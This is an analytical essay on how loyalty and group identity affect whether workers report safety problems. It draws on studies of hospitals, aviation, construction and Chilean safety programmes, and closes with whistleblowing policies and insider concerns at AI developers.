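Loyalty may make members more willing to object to a bad habit but less likely to see the harm in it. Suppose a detached member sees the harm 60% of the time and, when she sees it, speaks up 30% of the time. She then objects 18% of the time overall. A loyal member speaks up 70% of the time when she sees the harm. If she sees it as often as the detached member, she objects 42% of the time. But if loyalty makes her think well of whatever the group does, so that she sees the harm only 20% of the time, she objects 14% of the time, less often than the detached member. Packer's studies mostly concern people who already see the harm, while the shared illusions Janis describes would stop them from seeing it. The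 two theories conflict only where Janis describes members who suppress their doubts, and Packer's results count against Janis on that point.

If this is right, a company with loyal crews has most to gain from showing them how their habits can harm the people they work with, rather than telling them to be braver.

### Telling a colleague, a manager, a regulator or the public

Anvari, Wenzel and colleagues (2019), in *The social psychology of whistleblowing*, argue that it matters which group a person identifies with and who receives the report. They distinguish dissent, where a member objects within the group that is doing wrong, from whistleblowing, where a member reports the group to someone outside it who could intervene. By this definition, a technician who tells the plant manager that her crew skips pressure tests is blowing the whistle on the crew, even though the report never leaves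 the company. Most research on loyalty and silence doesn't make this distinction and treats speaking up as one kind of act.

The technician may also identify with a wider group, such as the company, her profession or the public. If the crew's conduct violates that group's values, she feels that part of her identity is threatened and that she is responsible for putting things right. Identifying with the wider group should make her more likely to report the crew to outsiders, while identifying with the crew should make her more likely to object within it and less likely to expose it. Her choice also depends on how much influence she has within the crew and how much she can gain by bringing in an outsider who is able and willing to act.

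Applied to the skipped pressure tests, the model suggests something like this:

| Who hears about it | Loyalty that favours telling them | What would discourage her |
|---|---|---|
| A colleague in the crew | The crew | She has little influence, or expects ridicule |
| The plant manager | The company | Her crewmates may face punishment, or the manager may do nothing |
| A regulator | The profession or the people at risk | The company may face penalties and retaliate |
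| The public, through the press | Society at large | She may lose her career or face prosecution |

Anvari describes a 1980 analysis of 51 whistleblowing cases in which employees typically went first to their supervisors, then to more senior managers, and only then to regulators or the media. Thomas Drake, an employee of the US National Security Agency, first reported his team to the agency's senior management. When nothing happened, he went to the Department of Defense and other officials, and finally to a journalist. According to the model, at each stage the whistleblower comes to see those who failed to act as part of the group doing wrong. A company that ignores internal reports may therefore lead loyal employees to report it to outsiders.

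Workplace surveys fit parts of this account. North American directors of internal auditing who were more committed to their organisations were more likely to have reported wrongdoing they had seen. In a survey of more than 42,000 US federal employees, those with a stronger wish to serve the public were more willing to blow the whistle. In a separate survey of 8,500 employees, whistleblowers who used outside channels were less likely to be supervisors, which fits the idea that people go outside the organisation when they lack influence within it.

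Anvari's first experiment shows most clearly why it matters who receives a complaint. He asked 126 university students to imagine that a researcher had told them to give false answers that would support the research team's hypothesis. For half the students, the researcher in the story was a friend. The students rated from 1 to 7 how willing they would be to object to the researchers directly, and how willing they would be to report them to an ethics committee or another authority.

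| | Researcher is a friend | Researcher is not a friend |
|---|---|---|
| Objecting directly | 4.99 | 3.60 |
| Reporting to an authority | 3.61 | 4.52 |

Friendship made students more willing to object but less willing to report formally, so a study could find that close ties encourage or discourage speaking up, depending on which of the two it measured. However, the students were only saying what they would do about a hypothetical friend, and people may be less willing to speak up in a real situation.

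The experiment gave weaker evidence that identifying with a wider group leads to whistleblowing. Before reading the story, half of the students wrote about how science benefits the public and half about how it fails to. The favourable task raised identification with science by about half a point. Willingness to report was 4.36 after the favourable task and 3.78 after the other, a gap that chance could explain (p = 0.096).

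This experiment is too weak a test to refute the model. Across all the students, each extra point of identification with science was associated with about 0.47 extra points of willingness to report. If identification caused that difference, the writing task should have raised willingness by only about 0.25 points, which an experiment of this size would detect only about 12% of the time. But Anvari's other attempts to prime a wider identity did not significantly change willingness to report either, and a study in a staged chat room also did not support the model's predictions. The correlations fit the model, but nobody has shown that strengthening a wider identity makes people report their own group.

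### Better-led hospital units recorded more errors

Hospitals provide a more realistic test because staff there have to decide every day whether to mention mistakes. In a study of eight units at two teaching hospitals, *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (Edmondson, 1996), investigators found more drug errors in better-led units, the opposite of what Edmondson had expected. The medical investigators had looked for errors over six months by reading patients' charts, visiting daily and collecting confidential reports. The rate of actual and potentially harmful errors ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 per thousand patient days. It correlated 0.74 both with how well the nurse manager coached staff and with the quality of relationships in the unit.

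Edmondson proposed that the better units had higher error rates because their staff were more willing to admit mistakes, not because they made more of them. Differences in how ill the patients were didn't explain the association, which became slightly stronger when she adjusted for them. Unpreventable harmful drug reactions weren't related to how a unit was run, so the investigators don't seem to have been detecting more problems of every kind in the well-led units. A second researcher, who knew neither the error rates nor the survey answers, observed the units and ranked them by openness. His ranking closely matched the error rates, though one unit was clearly out of place.

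In the interviews, a nurse from the most authoritarian unit said her manager had made her feel "on trial" after she hurt a patient. Edmondson says in *Harvard Magazine's Secret Errors Kill* that managers of the more open units often wore scrubs and discussed their own mistakes with staff. She attributes the difference to small work groups of perhaps four to twenty people, because units in the same hospital varied so much.

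Close relationships evidently didn't stop these nurses from reporting errors, contrary to what one would expect if loyalty mainly made them protect each other. But Edmondson measured relationships and leadership, not identification with the group. With only eight units, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.74 runs from about 0.07 to 0.95. She also acknowledged that her data could not separate errors made from errors detected, so greater openness remains an interpretation, though a well-supported one.

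People sometimes keep quiet about problems for weaker reasons than loyalty or fear. Anita Tucker, working with Edmondson, later observed 26 nurses at nine hospitals that the two had chosen for their good reputations. The nurses met about one failure an hour, mostly obstacles such as missing supplies or information. In 93% of cases they found a quick fix, such as borrowing supplies from the next unit, and told nobody who could have dealt with the cause. They had little time, saw coping alone as a sign of competence, and thought it rude to interrupt busy colleagues. These norms kept problems hidden from the hospitals, even though the nurses were trying to help their patients.

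### Speaking across a group boundary in the air

Reporting becomes harder when the person who needs the information belongs to another group. In 1989 the pilots of a British Midland airliner shut down the wrong engine, and the plane crashed near Kegworth in England, killing 47 people. Cabin crew and passengers had seen signs of fire from the other engine, but nobody told the pilots. Some of the cabin crew later said they hadn't registered which engine the captain had named, so a lack of courage doesn't fully explain why nobody spoke up.

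Airlines train pilots and cabin crew to work as one team, but Clark, in *Flight Attendants Talking About Pilots*, identifies barriers between them, including flight attendants' relatively low position. Ford, O'Hare and Henderson (2013), in *Putting the "We" Into Teamwork*, tested whether changing how flight attendants saw themselves could help. They prompted some to think of themselves as group members and others as individuals, then measured their attitudes to teamwork and communication. The first group was more willing to cooperate with the other crew.

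This is better evidence of cause than a correlation between loyalty and cooperation, but the difference appeared on only one of three groups of questions, which makes it more likely that it arose by chance. The study also measured only how willing attendants said they were to cooperate. An attendant who ticks "agree" on a questionnaire may still hesitate to call the cockpit during an emergency, when the pilots are busy and she isn't sure what she saw.

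### Who leaves accidents out of the record?

A missing accident report can mean that a worker hid the injury, or that the worker reported it and the company left it out of its records. In 2008 Tahira Probst and colleagues studied 38 contractors on a large construction site in the United States. They compared the injury logs that each contractor had to keep for the federal safety regulator with the medical claims made through the site's insurance. The contractors logged 3.11 injuries per 100 workers and left out another 10.90 per 100 that they should have logged. Contractors with a poor safety climate left out 81% of the injuries they should have logged, and those with a good climate left out 47%.

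Each worker behind those missing entries had made a medical claim, so the workers had not kept quiet. The company did not pass the information on, and it had reasons to look safe to clients and regulators. This is closer to the behaviour that Umphress and colleagues studied than to a worker's silence for fear of his crewmates' jokes.

Workers also hide accidents. In a 2010 survey of 425 employees in five hazardous industries, Probst and Armando Estrada found that employees left about 2.5 accidents unreported for every one they reported to their organisations. Under-reporting was worse where employees thought the safety climate was poor or where supervisors enforced safety rules inconsistently. Neither study measured loyalty, so they don't show whether attachment to a crew makes workers more or less likely to report accidents.

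### The space shuttle Columbia

The loss of the space shuttle Columbia shows how people can raise a concern repeatedly without telling anyone who will act on it. About 82 seconds after launch on 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank and struck the left wing. NASA engineers saw the impact on film the next day. They formed a team to assess the damage and wanted military cameras or telescopes to photograph the wing in orbit. The accident investigation board counted three separate requests for such images, but managers obtained none. On 1 February, hot gas entered the damaged wing during re-entry, and the shuttle broke up, killing all seven astronauts.

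Some writers cite Columbia as an example of groupthink, though that description fits the managers better than the engineers. Foam had come off the tank on more than 80% of the earlier missions with good pictures, and every shuttle it had struck had come home. Managers had come to treat foam as a maintenance problem, and each safe return seemed to confirm this, much as a crew learns from months without an accident that it can skip a pressure check. According to the board, engineers then had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, when managers should have demanded proof that it was safe.

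The engineers still had doubts. Rodney Rocha, one of the leaders of the assessment team, asked for images by email and pressed the matter with his engineering managers. When he learned there would be none, he wrote a much stronger message, in which he called the decision wrong and close to irresponsible and cited the NASA posters that told staff to say so if something wasn't safe. He showed it to a colleague but never sent it. He told investigators that he had not wanted to jump the chain of command. In a later television interview, he said he was too low in the organisation to confront the head of the mission management team.

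Rocha behaved up to a point as Packer would expect of a committed member, since he saw a danger to the mission and raised his objections with people in his own part of NASA. Rank, rather than affection for his colleagues, seems to have stopped him from going further. In the terms of Anvari and colleagues, he had some influence among the engineers but little over the managers who could order the photographs, and he saw no acceptable way to reach someone who had that influence. Those managers also failed to look for dissent. The head of the mission management team tried to find out from other managers who needed the images, but she did not ask the assessment team, and she dropped the request when she could not find a formal requirement for it.

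Hindsight can distort an accident inquiry, as it may have done after the Snorre Alpha blowout, but the requests and the unsent email in the Columbia case date from before the accident. It is less certain that raising the concerns more forcefully would have saved the crew. The board judged that a rescue by the shuttle Atlantis would have been difficult but feasible if NASA had recognised the damage early in the flight.

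### Confidential reporting and just culture

Civil aviation has tried to make reporting less risky by changing who receives the report and what happens to the person who makes it. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain while approaching Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an air traffic clearance and descended too early. Six weeks before, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly avoided crashing. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

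The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, responded with a reporting programme of its own in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the body that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA therefore took over the collection of reports as a neutral third party, and the Aviation Safety Reporting System has worked in roughly this way ever since:

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or flight attendant sends NASA an account of what happened, with contact details on a separate strip.
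2. Analysts read it and may call the reporter to clear up anything they don't understand.
3. They return the strip and remove details that could identify the people involved.
4. They send out alerts about urgent hazards and add the anonymous account to a public database.

The FAA doesn't use these reports to punish people. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, even if the FAA finds out about it another way. This protection does not cover accidents, crimes or deliberate violations.

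Confidentiality protects the reporter's image and career, and it also reduces the conflict of loyalties. A first officer can describe how the captain misheard an altitude without exposing the captain to punishment. In Anvari's experiment, friendship made students less willing to report to an authority that might penalise the friend. That reason for silence is much weaker when the recipient cannot penalise anyone. But nobody can hold a particular crew accountable based on an anonymous report, so confidential reporting is a poor remedy for serious misconduct.

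Just culture extends the same idea to the employer. Under this policy, people can report honest errors without punishment, but reckless acts still bring sanctions. James Reason, a British psychologist, popularised it in 1997 as a middle course between blaming people for every error and excusing everything. A technician who leaves a valve half open because the diagram was wrong should be able to say so safely, but filing a report should not protect a technician who disables an alarm because it annoys him.

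One way to tell such cases apart is to consider whether another competent person in the same position might have done the same. This substitution test works well for slips, but the result is less comfortable when everyone shares the habit. If the whole crew skips the pressure test, a substitute would probably skip it too, so punishing the one member who admits it would be unfair and would teach the others to keep quiet. The result suggests that the problem lies with the crew's norm and the managers who tolerated it. Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher and former airline pilot, argues that who decides what counts as reckless matters more than exactly where the line is. Workers who think managers will draw it to suit themselves have little reason to trust the policy.

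Denmark changed its law in 2001 so that aviation staff could report incidents confidentially and without punishment. According to Peter Majgård Nørbjerg, who worked for the Danish air traffic control provider, controllers there filed 980 reports in the first year of the new system, compared with 15 the year before. Most of the rise must come from greater willingness to report, since flying in Denmark cannot have become 65 times more dangerous in a year. A wider idea of what was worth reporting may account for part of it.

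### Does a rise in reports mean more danger?

Few cases are as clear as Denmark's. If reports of drug errors on a ward double, nurses may be making twice as many errors or admitting twice as large a share of them. The number of reports is the product of the two:

reports = errors × share of errors that staff report

A second, independent way of finding errors can help to separate them. Suppose that investigators also review patients' charts and check how many of the errors they find had already appeared in staff reports. In an invented example, nurses report 30 errors in the first year. The chart review finds 40, of which nurses had reported 12, or 30%. If nurses report 30% of all errors, there were about 100 errors in total. Reports then rise to 60, which could have happened in two ways:

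| | Staff reports | Found in charts | Found by both | Share reported | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 30 | 40 | 12 | 30% | 100 |
| Later year, more candour | 60 | 40 | 24 | 60% | 100 |
| Later year, more danger | 60 | 80 | 24 | 30% | 200 |

The calculation assumes that errors that are easy to find in the charts are no more likely than others to be reported. If the obvious errors turn up in both places, the overlap will be too large and the estimated total too low.

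Edmondson found that errors investigators knew about only from voluntary reports correlated 0.79 with how well the nurse manager coached staff, while errors that also showed up in the charts correlated 0.31. We would expect this gap if good managers mainly affected what people were willing to report, but with only eight units, chance could easily produce a gap that large.

Fewer reports can also mean fewer errors. In a 2007 study of hospital nursing units, Timothy Vogus and Kathleen Sutcliffe found that units with more of the habits of high-reliability organisations reported fewer medication errors, especially where nurses trusted their manager. Nurses who trust their manager should be more willing to report mistakes, so these units probably made fewer errors rather than hiding them.

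Aviation's confidential reports can't be checked against a separate record of incidents, and NASA warns users of its database not to treat the number of reports as a measure of how often something happens. People can still learn from the reports how an altitude gets misheard or a checklist gets interrupted. A manager who sets a target for fewer reports gives loyal staff a reason to keep problems within the crew, and will probably meet the target whether or not the work becomes safer.

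## Can an organisation change group identity to improve safety?

An organisation can probably get its members to identify with it more, at least for a while, but no experiment has yet shown that this makes their work safer. The most direct test was a small before-and-after comparison, and the best randomised trials mainly changed other things, such as who gives advice to whom. Some of those changes improved safety at little cost, so a campaign to build identity has to be judged against simpler methods.

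### Posters and T-shirts

Managers often build loyalty through long relationships with employees or the company's reputation, but a temporary construction project has little time for either. Bae and colleagues therefore designed messages and symbols that promoted the project's identity and could go on everyday items such as posters and T-shirts. Over three months at two sites, 31 workers filled in 124 questionnaires, an average of four each, before and after the intervention.

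Workers reported feeling more attached to the project and acting more like committed members of it. They also reported more safety participation. The abstract contains no claim that rule-following or injuries improved, and no mention of comparison sites without the posters and T-shirts.

The improvement could have several other causes. Workers might have identified more with the project anyway as they got to know it over the three months. Printing the project's name on a T-shirt also makes it fairly obvious which questionnaire answers the researchers hope for. Finally, workers might repay the gift of a T-shirt with extra effort, whatever is printed on it, as social exchange theory would predict. Researchers could test this last explanation by handing out plain T-shirts at some sites and project T-shirts at others.

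The sample is also very small. With 31 workers, a single before-and-after comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a change of half a standard deviation, and would usually miss anything much smaller. When a study this small finds an improvement, its estimate tends to be too large. The result is still encouraging, since it suggests that a project can raise identification within weeks or months for the cost of some printing.

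### Assigned observers in four Chilean stores

A randomised experiment on workplace safety tested the effect of group identity separately from that of repeated contact between the same people. Brahm, Loch and Riquelme, in *The Breakdown and Recovery of Cooperation in Large Groups*, studied a programme in which front-line workers volunteer to be trained as observers. An observer asks a colleague's permission, watches him work for 10 to 20 minutes, notes safe and risky behaviour, and advises him on the risks. The programme's motto is "no spying, no naming, no blaming", and the observer never writes down the colleague's name.

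Records from 88 earlier sites showed that volunteers who joined late made fewer observations and dropped out sooner, probably because they got less credit from managers and colleagues than early volunteers did. The programme reduced accidents most where 4% to 8% of the workforce were active observers, and higher percentages seemed to weaken the effect.

In 2017 and 2018 the researchers tried to keep volunteer observers active in four home-improvement stores with about 1,100 eligible workers. In each store, half of the starting observers, chosen by lottery, each received a random list of workers to observe. The others could observe anyone not on a list. A store with 10 observers and 250 workers would have five lists of 25 people, so a worker on a list would be about five times as likely to meet the same observer again as a worker who was not.

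In two of the four stores, the letters that introduced these observers to their workers did not mention a group or name the other people on the list. In the other two, the letters told workers that they belonged to a group, gave it a name such as "Group 1", and named its members. If small groups work because they create a shared identity, the lists should have helped most in the stores where workers were told about their group. Two stores also posted a public ranking of observers, to test whether reputation made a difference.

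The last column of the table gives how much naming the groups added to the effect of the lists, so the total effect for stores with named groups is the sum of the two.

| | Average | Effect of assigned lists | Added effect of naming the groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations per observer per month | 5.02 | +0.97 | −1.52 |
| Other workers active as observers by May 2018 | 5.2% | +5.4 points | −7.2 points |
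| Risky acts recorded per observer per month | 3.47 | −0.99 | +1.15 |
| Workplace accidents per 1,000 workers per month | 3.7 | −3.0 | +4.7 |

Naming the groups cancelled the benefit on every measure, while the public ranking made no clear difference to the number of observations. Brahm and colleagues concluded that the lists worked through repeated contact, because people have more reason to cooperate with someone they will meet again. One worker told them that "you cannot hide" from an observer who keeps coming back. The new observers with lists also received more coaching from other observers, but it came as often from outside their group as from inside it, whereas people who identify with a group would be expected to favour its members.

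However, the letters with named groups did more than appeal to identity, because they also listed names and so seemed to break the programme's promise of anonymity. At this company, 30% to 40% of workers had been on strike in late 2016, and workers said in interviews that they worried about being spied on. The letters did the most harm at the start, when they reduced observations by about two and a half a month. This effect had almost disappeared by the end, as one would expect if workers gradually realised that the lists were harmless. The experiment therefore shows that an appeal to group identity can backfire, but it does not show what a better appeal would achieve. A fairer test would give each group a name and an emblem without telling anyone who else is in it.

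The accident result is weaker than it looks in the table. A fall of 3.0 from an average of 3.7 accidents per 1,000 workers per month would be a cut of about 80%, which is hard to believe. The analysis covers about 11,300 worker-months, so it includes only about 42 workplace accidents. Across all four stores, the accident rate was only 0.7 lower with the lists, which could easily be chance. The larger fall appears only when the analysis separates out the effects of the named groups and the ranking.

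Brahm and colleagues acknowledge that the study had only a 20% chance of detecting an effect of the size they estimated. They nevertheless put the probability that the finding is real at 80%, using this formula:

probability = power × R ÷ (power × R + false-positive rate)

Power is the chance of detecting a real effect, here 0.2, and they set the false-positive rate at 0.025. R is the odds, before seeing the data, that such an effect exists. They chose 0.5, partly because their other results were in the same direction. If R were 0.1, the answer would be 44%, so it depends heavily on how plausible the effect seemed beforehand.

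The fall in risky acts has a different weakness, because the observers recorded those acts. Someone who watches the same 25 people every month may start to judge them more leniently. Consultants who run the programme also worry that observers stop noticing unsafe habits in an area they know too well. The rise in volunteering is more convincing because it doesn't depend on anyone's judgement of what counts as risky.

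The experiment doesn't seem to have appeared as a full journal article yet. A 2022 working paper, *Cooperation in Large Organizations*, and a 2023 conference abstract, *Reciprocity and Large-scale Cooperation*, both attribute the results to reciprocity. In October 2026, Brahm's website still listed the study as a working paper, under another title.

### Feedback and free lunches in Boston

B-SAFE, a programme for construction sites, uses feedback and rewards but does not explicitly appeal to identity. In a trial near Boston that began in 2010, researchers recruited four pairs of sites and randomly chose one site in each pair to run the programme. Safety staff inspected these sites at least weekly and recorded safe conditions as well as hazards. Each foreman received a report on his own company's work, and posters showed the scores of every subcontractor and of the whole site. If the site's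 monthly score passed a target of about 95% safe observations, everyone got lunch and could enter a raffle.

The researchers measured safety climate on a scale from 0 to 50. The average score rose from 42.0 to 42.5 on the B-SAFE sites and fell from 43.3 to 42.4 on the other sites. After adjusting for differences between the workers, the researchers estimated a benefit of 1.64 points relative to the other sites.

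About 600 workers answered both questionnaires, but the researchers assigned the programme by site, and there were only eight sites. A stricter check is to compare the change at each B-SAFE site with the change at its partner site. The differences are 3.0, 1.7, 1.8 and 0.7 points, all in favour of B-SAFE. Their average is 1.8, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.3 to 3.3. The benefit is therefore probably real but small. Some of it may be catching up, since the B-SAFE sites started lower. The trial was too small to show whether injuries fell.

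The B-SAFE results also show why Bae and colleagues' study needed comparison sites. Scores at the B-SAFE comparison sites fell by almost a point without the programme, so a before-and-after comparison would have put the programme's effect at only 0.5 points. On a site where scores were already rising, the same method would have made a useless programme look effective.

B-SAFE may have unintentionally changed workers' group identity. Everybody on a site wins or loses the lunch together, which gives electricians and pipefitters a reason to think of the site as "us", although a poster that ranks their companies discourages this. Workers at B-SAFE sites said in focus groups that the trades had begun to watch out for each other, and that no subcontractor wanted to make the rest lose their lunch. The questionnaires did not measure identification, so nobody knows whether it rose or contributed to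 the result.

The programme cost about $3,000 per site for five months, plus an hour of staff time a week, at sites that already had regular inspections. Anyone proposing an identity campaign should have to show that it does better than this programme for the same money.

### Letters to small firms

The largest of these trials also cost the least per workplace. In *Collaboration, Workplace Practice Adoption, and Performance*, Brahm, Lafortune and colleagues (2026) worked with Chile's largest workplace safety association, whose experts regularly visit small firms. In 2013 the association randomly chose about 5,000 of 12,761 recently visited firms and sent each firm's manager a letter about teamwork, along with 20 pamphlets to share with workers. The pamphlet listed up to three of the firm's main risks, told workers that their manager had received a safety plan, and pointed them to training.

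Before the experiment, firms had 0.048 accidents per worker per year. Over the following 6 to 15 months, the rate in firms that were sent the letter was 0.006 to 0.008 lower. For a typical firm of 14 workers, that is about one fewer accident every ten years. Firms also booked more training on the risks covered in their pamphlets.

The fall in recorded accidents probably reflects a real improvement in safety. If workers had just stopped reporting minor accidents, those still recorded should have been more serious on average, but the average number of working days lost per accident fell by about 10% after a year.

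The effect is surprisingly large for a letter. In a follow-up survey, only about 37% of the firms remembered the package and had handed out the pamphlets. If the letter had no effect on the other firms, accidents at the 37% that did must have fallen by about 40%. Perhaps some managers acted on the letter and later forgot it, or chance made the estimate somewhat too high.

The pamphlet's title, "Workplace safety is everybody's work", comes close to appealing to a shared identity. But the pamphlet also contained practical information, and telling workers about the safety plan made the plan harder for a manager to ignore. The researchers didn't try to separate goodwill from mutual advantage. To isolate the effect of the appeal to shared identity, they would have had to send other firms the same facts without the language of teamwork.

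In *Collaboration, Workplace Practice Adoption, and Performance*, the letter lowered accidents by 0.015 per worker per year in firms with low staff turnover and had no clear effect in the others. Workers in low-turnover firms have more reason to cooperate because they expect to keep working together, as in the stores, but they have also had longer to identify with the firm. The letter also worked better in firms with few local competitors. That fits an identity explanation less well, because one would expect rivals to draw a firm's members together. However, these comparisons were exploratory, and firms with few competitors may differ from the rest in many other ways.

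The researchers also emailed some managers about their own firm's safety record, its safety plan or the cost of accidents. The emails had no effect on their own, and the letter seemed to reduce accidents only where the manager had also been sent an email. This suggests that a call for teamwork achieves little unless the manager knows what needs fixing. The result is tentative too, because managers opened only 24% of the emails.

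### Identity leadership and the 5R programme

A supervisor influences a crew every day, whereas posters and letters are brief, so Haslam and colleagues treat creating reliable organisations as mainly a task for leaders. Psychologists usually describe identity leadership as having four parts. A leader comes across as a typical member of the group, acts in its interests, shapes what membership means, and sets up activities that let members put that meaning into practice. At the chemical plant, a shift supervisor might do maintenance work alongside the crew, press head office for spare parts, talk about "the crew that finds leaks early", and open each shift with a review of small faults.

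The 5R programme trains leaders to do this in five steps:

1. **Readying:** Leaders learn why group identity matters for their work.
2. **Reflecting:** They find out which groups people belong to and care about. The supervisor may discover that the fitters think of themselves as fitters first, and that the night shift hardly feels part of the plant.
3. **Representing:** The group works out what it stands for and what it would like to become. A crew that is proud of quick repairs might decide that it also wants to be known for finding faults early.
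4. **Realising:** Members turn this into changes in the work, such as ten minutes at each handover to discuss faults.
5. **Reinforcing:** Leaders check progress and keep the changes going, for instance by telling the crew which of its reports led to a repair.

It makes sense to reflect before representing. Haslam and colleagues point out that no organisation has just one safety culture, because each department and team develops its own. A manager who skips reflecting may build a campaign around the company when most people care about their trade. Reflecting could also show where a dual identity, with both the crew and the site, is realistic.

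The best-known trials of the programme have not tested it on safety. In a 2020 study of basketball teams, players whose teams took part in a version of it reported more motivation, commitment to team goals and wellbeing than players in comparison teams. A randomised trial with workplace leaders, published in 2023, mainly measured how engaged and team-minded the leaders became. These are reasonable first steps, because a programme that didn't change leaders would be unlikely to change their crews. But neither study can show that the programme leads crews to value reporting.

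There is better evidence that supervisors can improve safety climate without any work on identity. In a 2014 randomised trial at a manufacturing company, Dov Zohar and Tal Polachek gave supervisors feedback on how often they discussed safety in everyday conversations with their workers. Safety climate scores improved by a similar proportion of the scale as in B-SAFE. A useful trial of the 5R programme would compare it with such feedback over the same number of hours, and count hazard reports and injuries as well as asking people how they feel about their team.

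### When loyalty buys silence or unpaid work

Haslam and colleagues expect people who share an identity with their leader to go beyond what the leader asks, which they call engaged followership. Haslam and another psychologist, Stephen Reicher, have used the same idea to explain Stanley Milgram's experiments of the 1960s, in which volunteers gave a stranger what they believed were dangerous electric shocks. They argue that the volunteers carried on because they identified with the scientists' cause. If that is right, a manager could use identity leadership to keep a leak quiet as effectively as to get it reported.

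Companies also have a financial motive to encourage workers to identify with them. The economists George Akerlof and Rachel Kranton argued in 2005 that identification can partly replace pay. Suppose a worker who doesn't care about the company needs a bonus of at least $10 a day to make an extra effort. A worker who would give up $4 a day to avoid feeling bad about slacking needs only $6. This can suit both sides, since people often enjoy working for a group they believe in. But it also gives a company a reason to encourage identification instead of paying for the work.

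Safety citizenship is particularly open to this because it is voluntary by definition. In the programme the Chilean stores used, the first observers typically spend about 7% of their time on it in their first year, or nearly three hours of a 40-hour week, on top of their regular work and with no set payment. Brahm and colleagues note that employers try to give them some flexibility but find it hard. An appeal to loyalty might attract more volunteers, but if they are already stretched, the extra hours could make them tired and so less safe.

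Two studies of American workplaces suggest that the danger is real. In *Engineering Culture* (1992), Gideon Kunda described a technology company that deliberately encouraged its engineers to identify with it. Many worked very long hours, and burnout was common. James Barker reported in 1993 on a factory that had replaced supervisors with self-managing teams. Team members wrote their own rules, such as rules on punctuality, and enforced them on each other more strictly than the supervisors had. A crew could enforce silence about a colleague's mistake in the same way, although neither study was about safety.

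A company can use loyalty in subtle ways to keep workers silent about injuries. If it gives the whole crew a prize for 200 days without an injury, it never has to tell anyone to hide a cut hand. An injured worker can see that her friends would lose the prize if she reported her injury, and this will weigh on her more in a close crew. B-SAFE's designers avoided this by rewarding safe conditions, which inspectors could check themselves, instead of low injury counts.

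A company that wants to build identity for safety can take similar precautions. It can pay people for the time they spend on safety and keep a reporting channel that doesn't go through the crew or its supervisor. It can also let workers help decide what the identity stands for, including the right to stop a job. Before and after the campaign, it should ask people whether they feel they belong and whether they would tell management something unwelcome. If more people say they belong but fewer say they would speak up, the company should stop the campaign.

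## What is known about reporting and compliance in organisations that build or use advanced AI?

Neither AI developers, the organisations that train advanced AI models, nor outside researchers seem to have published a validated safety climate survey of a developer's staff. The evidence about developers is therefore indirect, and comes from written policies, whistleblower laws, accounts from a few insiders, and some incidents that show how companies and their employees behaved. More survey evidence exists about AI deployers, the organisations that use such models in their own work or services. Researchers have asked tens of thousands of employees whether they break workplace rules on AI or conceal that they use it, and around half of those who use AI at work say they do.

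### What developers' staff have told outsiders

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports insiders who want to raise concerns, has come closest to surveying AI developers' staff. It invited employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta to answer anonymous questions about what stops them from speaking up and how their companies evaluate concerns. AIWI promised a report, but no results seem to have appeared. Respondents don't have to name their employer, so AIWI can't always tell which answers come from the same company, and the results may therefore not amount to a measurement of safety climate.

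AIWI has also interviewed current and former insiders. In *AI Companies*, its call for developers to publish their whistleblowing policies, AIWI reports that a large share of these insiders didn't know about or didn't understand their employer's whistleblowing system. One respondent expected official channels to bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". A former insider said managers would automatically hear about anyone who took training on how to report. AIWI doesn't quantify the "large share", and people who agree to talk to a whistleblower organisation are probably less trusting than their colleagues.

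Some published scores for culture are based on company documents, with no evidence from staff. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, 75% for having a strong speak-up culture. The evidence was two sentences in xAI's framework, in which the company promises anonymous reporting and protection from retaliation. xAI also got 50% for risk culture, partly because it plans to survey its employees, but the survey is about future developments in AI, such as benchmark results. Neither score shows whether an engineer at xAI would tell her manager that a test had gone wrong.

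### The exit agreements of 2024

Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's research on controlling future AI systems, resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote publicly that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Journalists then revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees for a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign, risking nearly $2 million (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). OpenAI backed down after the press coverage.

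An agreement like this can silence people who feel no loyalty to the company, so their silence doesn't show how strongly they identified with it. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many of the people who signed would otherwise have spoken out.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wanted an anonymous way to raise concerns with the company's board, regulators and an independent organisation. They added that ordinary whistleblower law focuses on illegal activity, whereas many of the risks they worried about were not yet regulated. According to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024), OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a safety committee. OpenAI has since stated that the hotline opened in April 2024, but an internal hotline does not meet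 the request for a way to reach regulators and an independent organisation.

AIWI has examined six publicly named AI whistleblowers, including Timnit Gebru, who raised concerns about AI ethics research at Google. All six tried internal channels before going outside the company, as in the 1980 analysis of 51 whistleblowers. In every case the company changed something. But these cases are public because somebody went outside the company, so they exclude employees whose managers fixed the problem and those who gave up. *The OpenAI Files*, a collection of concerns about OpenAI's leadership and culture (Fortune, 2025), has a similar limitation because two watchdog groups critical of the industry compiled it.

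### How staff can raise concerns

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) gives four developers' answers to a questionnaire about their whistleblowing rules. A fifth, the Chinese company Z.ai, declined to answer. The answers are self-reported and current as of November 2025.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the policy public? | Yes | No | Yes | No |
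| Does it cover safety concerns that may break no rule? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Can staff report anonymously? | Yes, with technical safeguards | Yes, with technical safeguards | Yes, with technical safeguards | Yes, but it specifies no safeguards |
| Does it protect people who go outside the company? | Fully | Fully | Fully | Only if they go to a regulator |

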